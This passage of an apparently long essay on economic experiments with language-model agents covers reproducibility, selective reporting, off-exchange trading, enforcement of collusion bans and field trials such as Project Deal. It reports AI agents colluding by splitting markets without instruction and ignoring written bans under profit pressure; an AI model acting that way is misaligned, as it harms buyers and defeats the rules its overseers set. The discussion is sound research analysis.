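| Reported runs | One session of five periods | Ten for each model, with five periods each |
| Offers | The experimenters record prices and match a bid and an ask that cross | An offer must improve on the best standing one, and trades at once if it crosses the other side |
| End of a period | Three final calls bring no new prices | Traders have used 300 turns |
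| Offers that would lose money | Not allowed | The prompt forbids them, but the software accepts them |

Jia and Yuan's market seems to have performed better than they concluded. It had six trades, the equilibrium quantity, in four of the five periods, and the average price was between $2.02 and $2.20, against an equilibrium of $2.00. In the last period, the average price was about as close to equilibrium as in Smith's session. GPT-5.4, a much newer model, never averaged more than 3.8 trades.

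They based their conclusion on a "coefficient of convergence", which went from 4.17 to 20.00, 11.33, 11.83 and finally 2.67. This appears not to be Smith's alpha, because in every period it equals the gap in cents between the average price and $2.00, to within a cent. It leaves out the spread of individual prices. A gap of 20 cents implies an alpha of at least 100 × 0.20/2.00 = 10, but the exact alpha can't be calculated without the individual prices. The coefficient therefore can't be compared with Smith's 11.8 or with the alphas from 2026. Even if the coefficient is taken at face value, one session in which it rises and then falls is too little evidence to tell whether the model can't learn or just had an unlucky second period.

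The closing rule is a plausible reason for the difference in the number of trades. Under the 2024 rules, GPT-5.4's one-cent haggling could have continued until the traders stopped posting prices, and the final calls would have warned them that the market was about to close. The older model may also have conceded on price more readily.

One new experiment would help to separate these explanations. Let Y(model, rules) be the average number of trades, where "rules" covers the whole set-up, including the prompts. Then

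Y(new, new) − Y(old, old) = [Y(new, new) − Y(new, old)] + [Y(new, old) − Y(old, old)].

The only missing term is Y(new, old), GPT-5.4 trading under the 2024 set-up. With that term, the first bracket gives the effect of the set-up on GPT-5.4, and the second gives the effect of changing the model under the old set-up. Measuring it does not require access to the older model, though the second bracket would still rest on that model's single session. Testing whether the older model would also have stalled under the 300-turn limit would require running it again, and "ChatGPT-4.0" does not identify an exact version.

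### Models that change or disappear

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) shows how quickly such access problems arise. It examined 85 papers on language models from two 2024 software-engineering conferences. Eighteen used OpenAI models and came with seemingly complete code and data. Only five of these could be rerun, and none of the five fully reproduced the original results. At least four of the 18 relied on models that OpenAI had since retired.

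One paper reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of Python programs into other languages. When Angermeir and colleagues reran the experiment fifteen times, they got between 46% and 55%. They may have used a different version of GPT-4, since the original paper did not state which one it used, but the difference may also come from the software environment, which they had to rebuild. Results from market experiments may be more or less stable than these results from programming tasks.

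Providers sometimes redirect a model's name to a newer version without notice. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera describe a study by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling that gave the same models the same labelling tasks over several months. The answers varied enough to affect the statistical significance of later results. Answers from a Llama model installed on the researchers' own computer varied less than those of human coders. If every experiment included at least one downloadable model, later researchers could repeat it with the same model, although the models that companies deploy may behave differently.

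A silent update can also distort a comparison within one study. If an experimenter runs all the call markets in March and all the double auctions in April, an update between them will look like an effect of the rule. Running the two kinds of market in random order over the same days prevents this, much as random assignment does with people.

Default settings cause a similar problem. A provider can change them, so reporting only that a study used the defaults tells a later researcher little. Struski and colleagues left every setting at its default, but recorded that this meant a temperature of 1. Some software makes full reporting impossible. For part of its data, *AgentFairBench* used a program that let the researchers choose only a general tier of model and did not report the exact version or let them set the temperature.

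### Cheap reruns and selective reporting

Repeating an experiment with people means recruiting and paying another group, whereas four of the language-model studies that Angermeir and colleagues reran cost only $30 to $40 each for 30 repetitions. Low costs make larger samples possible, but they also make it easy to keep adjusting an experiment until it gives the desired result. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera note that nobody expects researchers to report every prompt they tried.

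If a rule has no effect and a researcher tests it with *k* independent prompts, the chance that at least one test is significant at the 5% level is

1 − 0.95ᵏ,

which is 40% for ten prompts and 64% for twenty. Prompts for the same model are not fully independent, so the true figure would usually be lower, but it would still be well above 5%.

Preregistration, publishing the plan before collecting the data, is the usual remedy, and Camerer and colleagues used it for all 18 replications. For a market of language models, the plan should fix the prompts, the models, the number of markets, the main outcome and the grounds for excluding a run. Preregistration offers weaker protection with language models than with people, because a researcher can privately run the whole experiment in an afternoon and then register a plan that has already worked. A stronger plan would include conditions the researcher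 can't test beforehand, such as values and costs drawn from a later public lottery, or the next model a named company releases.

### Replies that the software cannot use

How software handles invalid replies can create or remove an effect as large as a market rule's. Suppose a buyer and a seller would always agree on a price, but the software can't read 10% of replies. If it counts an unreadable reply as a pass, as Chupilkin's does, the trade happens 81% of the time (0.9²). If it asks once more, the chance that a trader fails twice is 1% (assuming failures are independent), and the trade happens 98% of the time (0.99²). The difference is 17 percentage points, the same as the average gap between Chupilkin's call market and double auction.

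Discarding every market with an invalid reply is no safer, because it keeps only the markets in which the model followed the format, and a complicated rule will lose more markets than a simple one. The experimenter should therefore count invalid replies separately for each model and rule, and check whether handling them differently changes the conclusion. Chupilkin kept the raw replies, which makes this check possible without running any model again.

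### What a study should report

Someone who wants to rebuild a market or a vote among language models needs at least the following:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Rules | Order of turns, closing rule, tie-breaking, and what happens to offers that would lose money |
| Environment | All values, costs or payoffs, and how agents receive their roles |
| Prompts | The full text under each rule, and how the software adds the history |
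| Models | Exact version, provider, dates of the runs, and every setting, including defaults |
| Memory | What each agent keeps between turns, periods and markets |
| Invalid replies | How the software treats them, and their number for each model and rule |
| Runs | Number of independent markets, random seeds, and any runs left out |
| Choices | The plan made in advance, and the other prompts and models tried |
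| Files | Code, raw replies and the analysis |
| Cost | Amount of text processed and money spent |

Few studies of agents come close to this. Downes reviewed 28 published simulations and found that how the software builds prompts and reads replies was undetermined in 77% of cases. None of the 28 fully specified its main request to the model. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) scored papers from 0 to 1 on how much they reveal about their tests. Eight papers on agents averaged 0.38, and four on older tests without agents averaged 0.66. None of the eight reported the cost of running the models. This was a pilot by a single auditor, so the exact scores mean little, but the omissions are similar to those Downes found.

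*The PIMMUR Principles* covers validity, such as whether agents can guess the purpose of the experiment, rather than reporting. Only 14 of the 576 simulations it audited (2.4%) satisfied all six of its principles, and some papers reported too little for the auditors to judge every principle.

The two market studies do better than this on several points. Struski and colleagues released their code and data and gave dated version names for both OpenAI models. Chupilkin recorded the random seeds and promised to release the raw replies, but only one of the four model names, Claude's, includes a date.

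A certificate does not guarantee that the files will keep working. Angermeir and colleagues found that about half of the papers whose materials had earned a "reusable" badge no longer met its requirements a year later. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that the papers they audited left out information but contained no false statements. They conclude that software that automatically records the settings of each run would help more than stricter reviewers. This seems right, since the program that runs a market already has nearly everything in the table except the researcher's plan and the abandoned attempts.

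## From the test to real use: enforcement and transfer

Repeating an experiment shows only how participants behave in that experiment, even when many teams get the same result. To apply the result to a real market or vote, researchers need what Smith called parallelism, the assumption that laboratory findings also hold elsewhere when the relevant conditions are similar. Astronomers make a similar assumption when they use physical laws tested on Earth to explain the stars.

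Smith had two replies to the complaint that experiments are unrealistic. One is that an experiment designed to test a theory needs to contain only what the theory contains. If critics object that a laboratory market has no advertising, but the theory doesn't include advertising either, they are criticising the theory as much as the experiment. His other reply is to ask for evidence from the field that the missing factor matters. The complaint is speculation until there is such evidence, and then researchers should add the factor to the theory.

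Unrealistic conditions can even be informative. Smith describes experiments by Fouraker and Siegel in which two or three sellers of an identical product tended to drive the price down to the competitive level. The experiments suggest why such markets are rare in practice: competing this way is unprofitable, so firms try to make their products different.

The reply about theories is weaker for market experiments with language models, because there is no established theory of which conditions affect how a model trades. Chupilkin, for example, tested unpaid models with one set of values and costs, and warns against treating the results as stable facts about language models in general. Only field data can show whether the call market would still beat bargaining in a real marketplace.

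### Testing a market before it opens

Economists also use laboratory experiments to compare market designs before a government adopts one. In *Designing Organizations for Trading Pollution Rights*, Ledyard and Szakaly-Moore compared two ways for firms to trade pollution permits. Trading lowers the cost of reducing pollution because firms that can cut it cheaply can sell permits to firms that can't.

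An efficient design may still fail politically. Suppose that moving all of firm B's permits to firm A would raise A's profit by $1 million and lower B's by $500,000. If the government sells the permits and A buys them all for $750,000, A gains $250,000, but B loses $500,000 and will oppose the new system. If the government instead gives each firm enough free permits to match its past pollution, B can sell its permits to A for $750,000, and both firms gain $250,000.

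Both designs therefore started by giving firms free permits. In one, firms traded them in a double auction. In the other, all the permits went into a sealed-bid auction, where the highest bidders bought them at a single price and the original holders received the revenue. Ledyard and Szakaly-Moore tested each design with permits spread evenly among the firms and with one firm holding all of them. They compared efficiency, price stability and the division of the gains. They also measured efficiency separately for the first few periods, because a real agency may issue permits only once every several years, which gives firms few chances to learn. The double auction did better overall.

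Like most laboratory markets, these rely on the experimenter to make sure that every trade follows the rules and that participants can't take their business elsewhere. Real firms can make private deals, break promises or refuse to take part.

### When traders can leave the exchange

Campbell, LaMaster and colleagues (1991), in *Off-Floor Trading, Disintegration and the Bid-Ask Spread in Experimental Markets*, dropped part of this assumption by letting people trade outside the exchange. The team, which included Smith, got the idea from meetings with futures exchange officials. Exchanges forbid their members to trade privately, but some do so in secret, so nobody can collect systematic data on these trades.

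Five buyers and five sellers traded for 15 periods in a computerised double auction. In some sessions they could also send a written offer to the person sitting next to them. Written offers were slower than using the computer and reached only one trader, so the researchers doubted that anyone would send one unless it saved them fees.

People did trade privately, mainly because of the gap between the best public bid and the best public ask. At one point the bid was $4.12 and the ask was $4.43. A buyer privately offered a neighbour $4.35 each for three units, and the neighbour accepted within seconds. The buyer paid 8 cents less per unit than the public ask, the seller got 23 cents more than the public bid, and neither revealed to the rest of the market that they were willing to compromise on price. In the one session with recorded times for private trades, 27 of the 35 were at prices between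 the public bid and ask.

People traded more privately when they could trade in bulk, and more still when they had experience. In sessions where the equilibrium price kept shifting, people limited to one unit per private trade averaged 2.5 private units per period. In two sessions that allowed blocks of three, the averages were 3.6 and 4.5. Traders who had already taken part in two sessions averaged 7, more than a third of the equilibrium quantity of 18.

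Average efficiency was about 96% in the session with single units and 90% in the session with the most experienced traders, although experience usually raises efficiency. Each figure comes from one session, and Campbell and colleagues consider the evidence of harm weak. In another session, where private trades carried lower fees, two-thirds of trading moved off the exchange with no lasting loss of efficiency. But the experimenters fixed the private price in that session at the exchange's average. The exchange itself has more to lose, because private traders use its public prices without bringing it any business.

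Some rules give participants less reason to leave than others. In the earlier example with three students and three schools, top trading cycles places student 2 at school X and student 3 at school Z. Student 3 would rather be at X, and X prefers student 3 to student 2, so student 3 and X could both gain from a private arrangement. Under deferred acceptance, no student and school can both gain this way. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* concludes that rules designed for self-interested participants work even more consistently with language models than with people. But the software carried out every match, so we can't tell from the experiment which matches the agents would have kept if they had been free to leave.

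Models may also be less likely than people to stay out of a market. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) repeated an experiment in which experts sell services to less informed consumers and anyone can stay out of the market. Human sellers took part 50% to 60% of the time, while the models' participation was often close to 100%. Some models kept trading when they would have earned more by staying out. High participation by language models is therefore poor evidence that a market serves them or their users well.

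### A written ban and an enforced one

With AI agents, a rule may be only a sentence in a prompt. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested how much enforcement adds in a market with Cournot competition, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. In equilibrium, no firm can earn more by changing only its own output.

Two firms, each run by a language model, made the same two products. The design follows an experiment by Lin, Ojha and co-authors, in which one firm could make product A for $40 and product B for $50, and the other had the opposite costs. If the highest price any buyer will pay is $100, each firm in equilibrium makes about 64% of the product that is cheaper for it and 36% of the other, so some specialisation is normal. Firms can collude by specialising further, until each product is left almost entirely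 to one of them. Lin, Ojha and co-authors saw language models do this without being told to collude.

The study scored collusion from 0 to 4 using two measures, specialisation and concentration. Specialisation is how unevenly a firm divides its output between the products. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares. In this example, it is 0.64² + 0.36², or about 0.54, in equilibrium and 1 under a monopoly. Each measure counts as a sign of collusion only if it is above its equilibrium level.

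In the first version, firms traded without any governance. In the second, their prompts included a notice that prohibited collusion, market division and output restriction and warned of possible monitoring, but nothing happened to firms that ignored it. In the third, software checked the firms' output and could issue warnings, fine a firm 35% to 100% of a round's profit, or suspend it. Firms that changed their behaviour could regain good standing. The researchers ran each version 90 times, using six pairings of GPT-5 mini, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

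| | No governance | Written ban | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (a score of 4) | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Concentration above equilibrium | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialisation above equilibrium | 137% | 125% | 27% |

With the costs above, one firm makes about 89% of a product when concentration is 49% above equilibrium, and about 76% when it is 18% above.

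Sanctions lowered the average score in all six pairings, but the pairings reuse the same three models, so they aren't six independent confirmations. The written ban had mixed effects. It lowered the score from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms ran on Grok 4 Fast, and raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when both ran on GPT-5 mini.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the difference with a simple condition. Sanctions deter a firm that cares only about profit if

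p × S ≥ gain from colluding,

where *p* is the probability that collusion leads to a sanction and S is what the sanction costs the firm. If collusion adds $300 to profit and the probability is 25%, the sanction has to cost at least $1,200. A ban without a penalty has an S of zero, so it works only if the model is willing to obey. That willingness varies. In the pricing experiments described earlier, one instruction not to collude pushed prices almost down to cost, while another lowered them only part of the way. The study's general conclusion that prohibitions don't reliably restrain agents under pressure to make profits is fair, but some written bans do work.

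Besides adding sanctions, the third version used the prompt in every round to give each firm its status, a list of what the software was monitoring and advice to "diversify across commodities", which is exactly how to get a lower collusion score. The software imposed 427 fines, so the sanctions were more than a threat, but some of the improvement may have come from the advice. Repeating the test with the same advice and no fines would show how much.

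The score has a more serious weakness, because the software monitored the same two measures that determine it. Suppose the firms make equal amounts of both products but cut their output until each price rises from its equilibrium of about $63 to $70. Both firms would earn more than in equilibrium, but their collusion score would still be 0, because neither concentration nor specialisation would be above equilibrium. The software also checked for synchronised changes in output, so it might have detected these cuts even though the score would not reflect them. Total profits were 16% lower with sanctions than without governance, but the fines may account for part of the difference. Comparing prices and total output with their equilibrium levels would be a better test of whether customers benefited.

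### Commitments that agents can't break

Sanctions punish bad behaviour after it happens, but software can also make promises binding in advance. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to sustain cooperation in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Six models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, were told to earn as many points as possible for themselves and made over 50,000 decisions.

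In their prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Suppose the players sign a contract under which anyone who defects gives the other player 2 points. A lone defector then ends up with 1 point and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does.

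Repeating the game can also make cooperation worthwhile. With an 80% chance of another round each time, players who keep cooperating each earn an average of 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 points. A player who defects once and then faces defection in every later round earns an average of 3 + 0.8 × 1/(1 − 0.8) = 7.

The table gives average scores for all four games, where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates:

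| Arrangement | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | Players meet once and choose | 0.07 |
| Reputation, full history | Players meet new partners and see their past games, as well as those of their partners' past partners | 0.23 |
| Reputation, short history | Players meet new partners and see only those partners' past games | 0.32 |
| Repetition | The same players keep meeting | 0.59 |
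| Mediation | Players can let a mediator choose for them, and its choice depends on who else has done so | 0.70 |
| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on their choices | 0.80 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that in theory all these arrangements except the single game can sustain full cooperation, though for the short history the proof uses a weaker kind of equilibrium. The two that worked best, mediation and contracts, are the two with binding commitments. Software makes the mediator's choices and transfers the contract's payments, so an agent can't back out once it has agreed. With repetition and reputation, software only pairs the players and keeps the records, and cooperation depends on how agents react to what they see.

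The study had no contracts that agents could break, so it doesn't show that binding commitments caused the higher scores. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that models may simply find contracts and mediators easier to understand than a partner's history, and cautions that other versions of the same arrangements could rank differently. Binding commitments seem to matter less once weaker players are gone. In a simulated population where the more successful models became more common, the score for repetition rose to 0.99. A new platform open to anyone's agents may not start with such a population.

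A binding contract can still be a bad deal for one side. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned an average of 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 0.56. Contracts can also hurt outsiders, because a contract that makes competing sellers cooperate is an enforceable cartel against their buyers.

In *House Rules*, the software controlled the scoring, the payments and whether agents could see reviews of the code they bought. Agents made 12.2 purchases in three hours when reviews were public and buyers paid sellers, 2.5 when the reviews were removed, and 32.0 when the reviews stayed but purchases were free for the buyer. The agents had the same cooperative prompt each time, so these rules had a large effect on trading. More purchases don't necessarily mean a better market, though, since a buyer who pays nothing has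 little reason to refuse useless code.

The same test environment included a poker tournament that scored agents by finishing place. This led to extreme "laddering", in which a player tries to outlast the others instead of winning chips, in 19 of 291 cases. Fewer than one case would be expected by chance.

These experiments differ in how much they left to the agents:

| Experiment | What the software enforced | What depended on the agents |
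|---|---|---|
| Written ban on collusion | Prices and production limits | Obeying the ban |
| Sanctions for collusion | Prices, production limits, fines and suspensions | Changing their output to avoid sanctions |
| Repetition and reputation | Pairings and records | Rewarding cooperation and punishing defection |
| Mediation and contracts | The mediator's choices and the agreed payments | Proposing and accepting a good arrangement |
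| Code market | Scoring, payments and access to reviews | Following the cooperative prompt and choosing what to buy |

Some markets enforce one step of a deal and leave the next to the agents. In *Diagon* (2026), where agents hire one another, the software runs the bidding, but the agent that ordered the work decides after delivery how much to pay. A result from that market may not hold on a platform that collects the payment in advance.

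### Agents that trade for real people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in December 2025 in which 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to trade and at what prices. The agents then negotiated on Slack without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

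Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time and told the employees only afterwards which one counted. In two of them, a random draw gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are substantial differences given the median price of $12. The employees barely noticed the difference between the models. Of the 28 who had Opus in one of these markets and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

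Simulated negotiations had already shown an effect in the same direction as the field trial. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested agents that bargained on behalf of consumers and merchants, and Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that stronger agents could exploit weaker ones.

In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who requested it. In *Agentic Interactions*, an experimental market where people wrote their agents' instructions, results depended heavily on who had written them. These findings are compatible because people's instructions can differ in many ways besides aggressiveness. Anthropic also based everyone's prompt in Project Deal on a short interview, which may have removed some of the differences between people.

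The 186 deals in Project Deal are weak evidence against Chupilkin's finding that bilateral bargaining was the least efficient of five market rules. Project Deal's agents could choose their partners and make counteroffers, which Chupilkin's could not. The number of deals is also a poor measure of efficiency, because more than 500 items were on offer and nobody knows how many of the unsold ones were worth more to a potential buyer than to their owner. That number could be roughly estimated from the prices people gave in the interviews.

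Project Deal also had unusually good enforcement. Anthropic settled the payments through gift cards, and sellers handed their goods to colleagues. On a public website, strangers could refuse to pay or fail to deliver.

Field trials sometimes contradict tests. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small office shop, which lost money. Employees talked the model into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Agents had done better in Andon Labs' simulated shop, where other AI programs played the customers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson thinks the main reason for the difference was that the office shop had human customers. A later trial, an AI-run boutique that opened in San Francisco in April 2026, was "limping along" two weeks later, according to The Star's *What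 happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026).

The shop trials showed that the simulation lacked participants who would try to exploit the agent. The trials involved one agent serving people, but the same problem applies to a market of agents. This is the kind of field evidence Smith asked for, and Andon Labs responded much as he recommended. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports that the new version of the simulation draws on experience from real deployments and includes adversarial suppliers.

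### What would justify using a test result

A test result is most likely to carry over if the real system enforces the same rules in the same way. If software will carry out every trade and agents will have no other way to deal with each other, a test with those features is a good start. If the rule will be a sentence in a prompt, the test should also state it in the prompt, and give agents a chance to break it and something to gain from doing so. If agents will be able to negotiate elsewhere, the test should include a private channel, as Campbell and colleagues' market did.

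Participants in two settings can reach similar totals while behaving differently. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language models achieved a surplus of 62% and people 59%, but they traded in very different ways. A new rule could therefore help one group and hurt the other. Researchers need to compare offers, refusals and attempts to break the rules, as well as efficiency, to find out whether a test predicts real behaviour.

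The strongest evidence would come from randomly varying the rules of a real market. *AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Deng, 2026) registers a field experiment that randomly varies how AI helps buyers bargain with real sellers on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace. The marketplace's rules stay the same, so the experiment won't show their effect.

Researchers could adapt Project Deal's parallel markets to do that. They could let agents negotiate freely in some copies and require sellers to post fixed prices in others, keeping the people, goods and models the same in all. A random draw at the end would decide which copy counted. The prices from the interviews would serve as values and costs, and researchers could survey people to check whether they were happy with the trades that looked efficient.

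Chupilkin found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's markets were more efficient with posted offers than with bilateral bargaining, so the prediction to test is that posted prices will do better than free negotiation. If they did, in several markets and with people who don't work for an AI company, a marketplace with similar agents and enforcement would have good reason to adopt posted prices. If free negotiation did better, an obvious possible explanation would be that it lets agents choose partners and make counteroffers. Researchers could add both features to the laboratory market and run it again.
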